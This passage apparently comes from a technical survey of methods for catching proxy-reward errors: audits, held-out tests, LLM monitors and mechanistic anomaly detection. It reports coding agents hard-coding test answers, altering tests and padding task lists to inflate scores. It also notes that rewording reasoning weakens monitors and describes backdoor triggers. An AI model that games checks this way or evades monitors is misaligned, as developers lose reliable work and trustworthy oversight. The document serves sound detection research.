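λ sets the strength of the correction. The projection P removes any part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows at that moment. Since acceptance is the sum of G and H, the correction adds to accepted correct answers whatever it takes from accepted errors.

They prove that accepted errors fall and correct answers rise if three conditions hold:

- The probabilities G and H change smoothly with the model's parameters, and both are above zero.
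- The audits cover every accepted error that the model might produce.
- The correction is strong enough to outweigh the push toward errors from the verifier's rewards.

If the correction also stays strong enough throughout training, the wrong share of accepted answers, q, stays below a limit:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

D is an upper limit on the pressure toward errors, and κ measures how effective the correction is. As the influence of the initial share fades, the limit on the share approaches D/(4λκ). If D is 0.4 and λκ is 1, that is 10%. Doubling the strength of the correction would halve it if D stayed the same.

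Audits can't realistically catch every error, but catching some can work if those errors push the model in roughly the same direction as the rest. Random audits also allow an unbiased estimate of ∇H if every accepted answer has a known, nonzero chance of being audited. If an audit finds an error that had a one-in-four chance of being audited, that error counts four times, to make up for similar errors that audits missed. Very small chances give very large weights, which make the estimate noisy.

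#### A language model that copied a hint

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and errors in the earlier pairs, so copying the hint earned full reward for a wrong answer.

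They first trained the model on demonstrations, of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint, and 40% had the wrong last pair. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, with or without the correction. The table gives results on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

| | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% | – |
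| Verifier rewards only | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0 |
| Correction, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 293 |
| Correction, a quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 72 |

With verifier rewards alone, the acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, so training appeared successful. A novelty detector fitted to the demonstrations would probably not have flagged the exploit, which was to copy the hint, because 30% of the demonstrations did the same.

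The projection mattered less than the audits. When all accepted answers were audited, a correction without the projection ended with 98.4% of answers correct. The projection helped early on. After five rounds, 85.0% of answers were correct with it, compared with 65.6% without it.

The experiment's conditions favored audits. There was one main exploit, the audit labels were exact, and more than half of accepted answers were wrong at the start. If only 1% had been wrong, 72 random audits would have had a 49% chance of finding no errors. The theory also assumes a verifier that never changes and never rejects a correct answer.

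### How many audits are needed

If a share e of outputs is wrong, the chance that n random audits find at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. To make this at least 95%, a developer needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e)

audits, which is roughly 3/e when errors are rare.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 53% | 4 |

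The last row comes from the example with 10,000 candidates, where familiar errors were 1% of all candidates but 53% of those the system accepted under the novelty penalty. An auditor who checked random candidates would need 299 audits to be reasonably sure of finding a familiar error. Because the search concentrates these errors among the accepted candidates, an auditor who checked only those would need 4.

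Auditors should mostly sample what the optimizer selects. For best-of-N sampling, this means judging the winning answers rather than typical candidates. When training or a stronger search changes what the optimizer selects, auditors need new samples, because the old ones may not contain new exploits.

They should also keep some random audits. Audits of selected outputs can't reveal good answers that the proxy underrates, since those are rarely selected. They also miss errors that the optimizer doesn't exploit yet. One week of 20 random audits has only an 18% chance of finding an error that affects 1% of outputs, but 15 weeks have a 95% chance. Random audits also give every output a known chance of being audited, which the weighting method of Moya and colleagues requires. If auditors check half of the selected outputs and 1% of the rest, each error they find among the rest counts as 100 when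 they estimate the overall error rate.

A single error is enough to show a problem only if the model should never make errors. Most models make some, so the auditor has to show that the error rate has risen. For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor needs about 70 random audits to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, and about 1,500 to detect a rise from 10% to 12%.

### Cost, slow outcomes and fooled auditors

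If an audit takes an expert 15 minutes, 299 audits take about 75 hours and 4 take one hour. Some outputs, such as a long computer program or a research plan, take far longer to audit. For others, the true value doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody can confirm this week whether a borrower will repay a loan over five years. An auditor can use an early sign instead, such as the first three payments, but this is another proxy and may fail for the same loans as the first proxy.

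The sample sizes above also assume that the auditor recognizes every error. If the auditor catches only a share c of errors, independently each time, the detectable error rate is c × e. The reviewers in the earlier example caught 30% of the bad answers that looked ordinary. With c = 0.3, an auditor would need 18 audits instead of 4 when 53% of outputs are wrong. If the auditor shares the bias that misled the original raters, c is zero for the errors that bias causes, so more audits will not reveal them.

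When developers use audits to correct training, auditors' mistakes matter more because the correction discourages only the errors they catch. The model may then learn to produce answers that fool both the verifier and the auditors. Developers can check for this by keeping some audits out of training and having people with more time, better tools or different expertise do them.

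## Detection with separate checks, monitors and internal signals

Audits can show whether outputs are right, but they take time and money. Developers can also use a second check that makes different mistakes from the proxy, a monitor that reads the work, or measurements of a model's internal computation. These three methods don't require a true label for each case, and each can reveal some errors on familiar inputs that a novelty score misses.

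### Checks that make different mistakes

A second check scores the same output as the proxy in another way, and a large difference between the two scores marks the output as suspect. Each score is the true value plus an error, so

proxy − check = proxy's error − check's error

If raters' preference for flattery adds one point to the proxy and nothing to the check, the two differ by one point. That difference disappears if flattery adds one point to both, just as a bias shared by all members of an ensemble cancels when their outputs are compared. A check that is less accurate than the proxy can therefore still be useful if its errors are different.

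For computer programs, the second check is often a set of held-out tests, which the developer hides from the coding agent (a language model that writes and runs code). The agent works to pass the visible tests. A program that passes those but fails the hidden ones is suspect.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared held-out tests with other ways of catching agents that cheat. The researchers gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent could read and edit everything in its folder, which held the problem, the test cases and the script that runs them. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also checked for edits to the test files and had language models judge the solutions. People then reviewed the cases that any of these methods flagged.

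Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's rules. The table shows how often three agents from 2025 cheated or took shortcuts.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded test answers, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Altered the tests, clear problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution, clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
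| Hard-coded test answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

A heuristic solution works on many inputs without solving the general problem. For example, it might return 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues don't count heuristic solutions as reward hacking. But a heuristic solution that passes the visible tests still exploits an error in them, because they mark it as correct when it doesn't solve the general problem.

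A further test of newer models in a common setup found no significant overall trend in cheating rates over time. Rates fell across Anthropic's reasoning models, although those models may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

Held-out tests flagged 14 solutions that had passed every visible test. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. On the clear problems, no solution with hard-coded answers passed every test. But of the six heuristic solutions from Claude Code that passed the visible tests, three also passed the held-out ones.

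These misses occurred because the held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. A program that is right on 99% of the inputs in such a collection has a 90% chance of passing ten random held-out tests.

The language-model judges did better. Each received the problem and the agent's final solution, and classified the solution as reward hacking, heuristic or legitimate. The comparison covered 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were reward hacks. On the clear problems, GPT-5 missed no hacks and wrongly flagged one legitimate solution. On the ambiguous problems, it missed two hacks and wrongly flagged two other solutions. Adding held-out tests helped only slightly.

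The judges' low miss rate may be an underestimate. People reviewed few of the solutions that no method had flagged, so an exploit that fooled every method would usually have counted as legitimate. Gabor and colleagues also expect contest problems to be easier to judge than large programs.

#### Tests of a different kind

Held-out tests can reveal more when they differ in kind from the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks. The visible tests tried each feature separately, while the held-out tests combined features, as the written specification required. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the parts that joined tables and grouped rows could not share information.

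In another task, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected programs by their scores on the visible tests, and it replaced this version with one that looked up stored answers to those tests. The new version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

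Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more of the gap between visible and hidden scores came from features that didn't work together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. The distinction matters to researchers who study why models cheat, but a developer who needs a working program has to find both kinds of failure.

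Developers could show agents the more demanding tests from the start, but Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they tried this. After they added combined-feature tests to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points.

Hidden tests also depend on their writer's idea of the correct answer. Suppose a payroll program applies a tax rate of 20%, and the government raises the rate to 22%. The program still passes every old test, visible or hidden. The developer could expose the error by entering the new rate once in the hidden tests, instead of checking every payslip.

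### Monitors that read the work

A monitor is usually a language model that receives a task description and a record of another model's work, and returns a suspicion score. It can flag an ordinary-looking result obtained improperly. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which tests monitors on the records of AI research agents, defines reward hacking by how an agent obtained its reward, so the reward alone can't show whether hacking occurred.

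*RH-Detect* tested six general-purpose language models as monitors on 5,021 cases from six of its datasets. Each monitor estimated the probability that a response was reward hacking, and an estimate of at least 50% counted as an alarm. The table leaves out one model that became unavailable before testing finished.

| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Accuracy, multi-step tool use | Accuracy, other cases |
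|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four strongest monitors in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in which agents use tools over many steps. The share of exploits they caught fell more, by about 25 to 28 points. Those datasets also differ from the others in length, types of exploit and labeling, so tool use may not be the only cause.

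The high overall scores may not carry over to a reward model with an unknown bias, because about 40% of the cases come from a dataset whose prompts state the flawed measure that the response can exploit. A monitor can easily recognize a recommendation letter stuffed with superlatives if its input states that the letter earns points for positive words. In ordinary use, neither the monitor nor the developer may have such information about what the reward model overrates.

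Training a monitor on known exploits doesn't reliably help it detect new ones. *RH-Detect* trained a small language model on five of the datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on the dataset with the stated measures it fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

A monitor's performance also depends on which parts of the record it receives. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compared monitoring with and without the agent's written reasoning. The monitor caught 82% of exploits at a 5% false-alarm rate when it saw the reasoning, and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. In a separate test, rewording the reasoning to remove any mention of cheating reduced detection most for the exploits that looked most like legitimate work.

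#### Honest failures and unfamiliar exploits

Honest mistakes can leave the same gap between a visible score and real progress as cheating. Kezendirane studied this in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) with an agent that had to match orders to delivery records. The visible score was the share of orders on the agent's list that it had marked complete. The agent could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work.

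In 60 runs, the agent tried to cheat 14 times and failed honestly 35 times. With one prompt, an eight-billion-parameter Llama monitor caught 13 of the 14 attempts but also flagged 20 of the honest failures. With another prompt, it caught only 4 attempts but flagged no honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught 9 attempts with the second prompt and flagged 1 honest failure. A simple program that looked for the two known forms of cheating caught all 14 attempts and raised 1 false alarm.

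Kezendirane then tested a form of cheating that neither the program nor the prompts named, in which the agent added unnecessary orders to the list and completed them. For example, an agent that has finished two of four required orders scores 50%, but adding four finished extras raises the score to 75%. Gemini, the monitor, usually described this correctly but failed to connect it with the score. It flagged none of the first 5 cases and none of 25 more, even though one of its prompts defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without real progress.

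Other monitors lack evidence about how the score is calculated. In a small test, *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task, the agent's record and the result, but no information about how the result was calculated. The model missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which is worse than guessing.

If developers use a monitor's verdicts to train the model it watches, those verdicts become part of the proxy. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that realistic monitors gave worse results in training than the trend for idealized monitors predicted. Its analysis suggests one reason is that a language-model monitor's mistakes follow patterns, such as being misled by reassuring text, and training can reinforce outputs that exploit them.

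A monitor can catch errors caused by a changed rule if someone gives it the new rule. For example, a monitor given the current blood-pressure guideline could flag a classifier that labels 135/85 as normal. It would still miss any change it hadn't been given. A monitor can also share the reward model's biases if both were trained on the same ratings.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A model can produce the same output for different reasons. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 proposal from the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of a diamond in a vault because the diamond will stay there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, but the computations behind it may differ.

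In mechanistic anomaly detection, the developer supplies a trusted set of cases on which the model is believed to work normally. The detector then scores each new case by how much the model's internal computation differs from its computation on the trusted set, without anyone having to understand that computation.

To test this idea, researchers need models with a known abnormal process. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in a question and to use a faulty method when the name was Bob. For example, Bob's method accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. The *MAD research update* from EleutherAI, the research group that ran the project, notes that Bob isn't always wrong but always uses the same fallible method.

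Mallen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict Alice's answers from each layer of the model. They treated the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions as normal and used Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the outputs on each new case were from them. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95.

#### A harder test with more names

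A detector could do well on that test just by noticing the name Bob. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for the correct method and 16 for the faulty one. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the correct-method names. The test used hard questions with the other twelve correct-method names and twelve faulty-method names, so a detector could not identify the faulty method just from a new name or a harder question.

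They tried many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some measured distances between internal features. Others estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer, then compared these effects with those on trusted cases. The table gives the detectors' average AUROC on four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
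| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic but was sometimes no better than guessing on other tasks. On some tasks, this was partly because a model had barely learned the faulty method. That doesn't explain Llama's results in the last two rows, because Llama had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names. The population task was also unusually hard because the correct answer was always yes in the trusted set and always no in the normal test cases.

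Across all tasks, detectors using Mahalanobis distance on internal features averaged 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. If the distances followed normal distributions with equal spread, the detectors would miss about 65% of faulty cases for Mistral and 77% for Llama at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Johnston and colleagues also split the questions by whether the two methods gave the same answer. For Mistral, the same distance score reached 0.83 when the answers matched and 0.79 when they differed, so the detector recognized the faulty method about equally well in both cases. An alarm is therefore evidence of an unusual process, and someone still has to check whether the output is wrong.

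#### Changing the weights slightly

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares how cases respond to small changes in the model, rather than comparing internal features directly. The method makes many copies of the model, each with slightly altered weights (the numbers learned in training), and measures each copy's loss on each case. The loss is higher when the copy gives a lower probability to the original model's answer. If two cases rely on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies.

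Suppose there are four altered copies:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted case | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| New case A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| New case B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Case A seems to depend on the same computation as the trusted case, and case B doesn't. In its basic form, the detector averages a new case's correlations with all the trusted cases and raises an alarm if the average is low. It doesn't need the correct answer to the new case, because the loss is calculated using the model's own answer.

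Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. The table gives AUROCs for a language model with two billion parameters.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best earlier method tested | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marker in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A user biography describing a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
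| A marker, with internal features trained to look normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results are impressive, but they don't quite test for an unusual reason behind an ordinary output. In all three rows, the trigger made the model produce the same hostile sentence, so the low correlations may partly reflect the strange output. The model in the last row was trained to evade Mahalanobis distance, and one trained to evade functional attribution instead might be harder to catch.

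Two other experiments used ordinary outputs. On image classifiers with backdoors, which output normal class labels, the method's average defense rating was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. The rating rises when more attacks are blocked and falls when accuracy on clean images drops, with a maximum of 1. On addition, a version of the method that compares all the test cases with one another separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But the trusted and test questions in that experiment were equally difficult, and addition was already one of the easier tasks for Johnston and colleagues' detectors. The result doesn't show whether the method would succeed on reviews or city populations.

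Functional attribution took about 12 seconds per case on the two-billion-parameter model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods that use internal features. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using functional attribution only on the cases it flags.

#### When the normal process is wrong

A more basic difficulty is that the developer has to trust the reasons for the trusted set's outputs as well as the outputs themselves. Keenan and colleagues tested this by adding backdoored images to the trusted set. When 5% of the set contained the same trigger as the test images, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the basic detector and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that groups trusted images by class. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

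A bias that the reward model learned from its raters can affect the whole trusted set. If the model adds a point for flattery by the same process in trusted and new answers, a new flattering answer will not look anomalous. Keenan and colleagues' theory suggests why hidden backdoors are easier to find. A backdoor has to work without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it relies mostly on weight changes that barely affect ordinary predictions. An ordinary bias is not separate from those predictions in this way, because it helps produce them.

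If the developer removed flattering answers from the trusted set, the detector might flag flattery. But the developer would already have to suspect flattery, and the detector might also flag deserved praise. A direct test, such as scoring the same answer with and without the flattery, would be simpler.

Learned shortcuts cause the same problem. The classifier that separates dogs from cats by color gets a white dog wrong by its usual method.

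Mechanistic anomaly detection also can't detect a change outside the model. It is a form of novelty detection applied to the model's computation, so the earlier proof about detectors without new labels covers it too.

The method could still catch some errors that ordinary novelty detection misses. For example, some of the demonstrations for Moya and colleagues' language model copied the hint, so copying was familiar behavior for the model. If a developer built a trusted set only from demonstrations that applied the digit rules correctly, copying might stand out as a different computation. A new but valid way of solving the task might also stand out, so alarms need a further check.

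### Matching methods to causes

The table compares how well each method can reveal errors from different causes. The entries for changes in a hidden variable or a standard apply to cases where the recorded inputs stay the same. "Labels" means fresh labels and audits, and "internal signals" means mechanistic anomaly detection.

| Cause of the error | Novelty score | Labels | Second check | Monitor | Internal signals |
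|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input is unlike the training data | Often | Yes | If it covers such inputs | Sometimes | Often |
| An unrecorded variable changed | No | Yes | If it measures the variable | If it receives the variable | No |
| The standard for a correct answer changed | No | Yes, under the new standard | If someone updates it | If someone tells it the new standard | No |
| Raters share a bias | No | If auditors don't share it | If it doesn't share the bias | If it doesn't share the bias | Rarely |
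| The model learned a shortcut | Rarely | Yes, if the sample includes exceptions | If it tests exceptions | If the work shows the mistake | Only if trusted cases avoid the shortcut |
| Training averaged away a rare subgroup | If its features stand out | If the sample includes enough of it | If it tests the subgroup | If it recognizes the subgroup | Rarely |
| A hidden trigger starts a different process | Sometimes | If the sample includes triggered errors | If it includes the trigger | If the work looks wrong | Often in tests |
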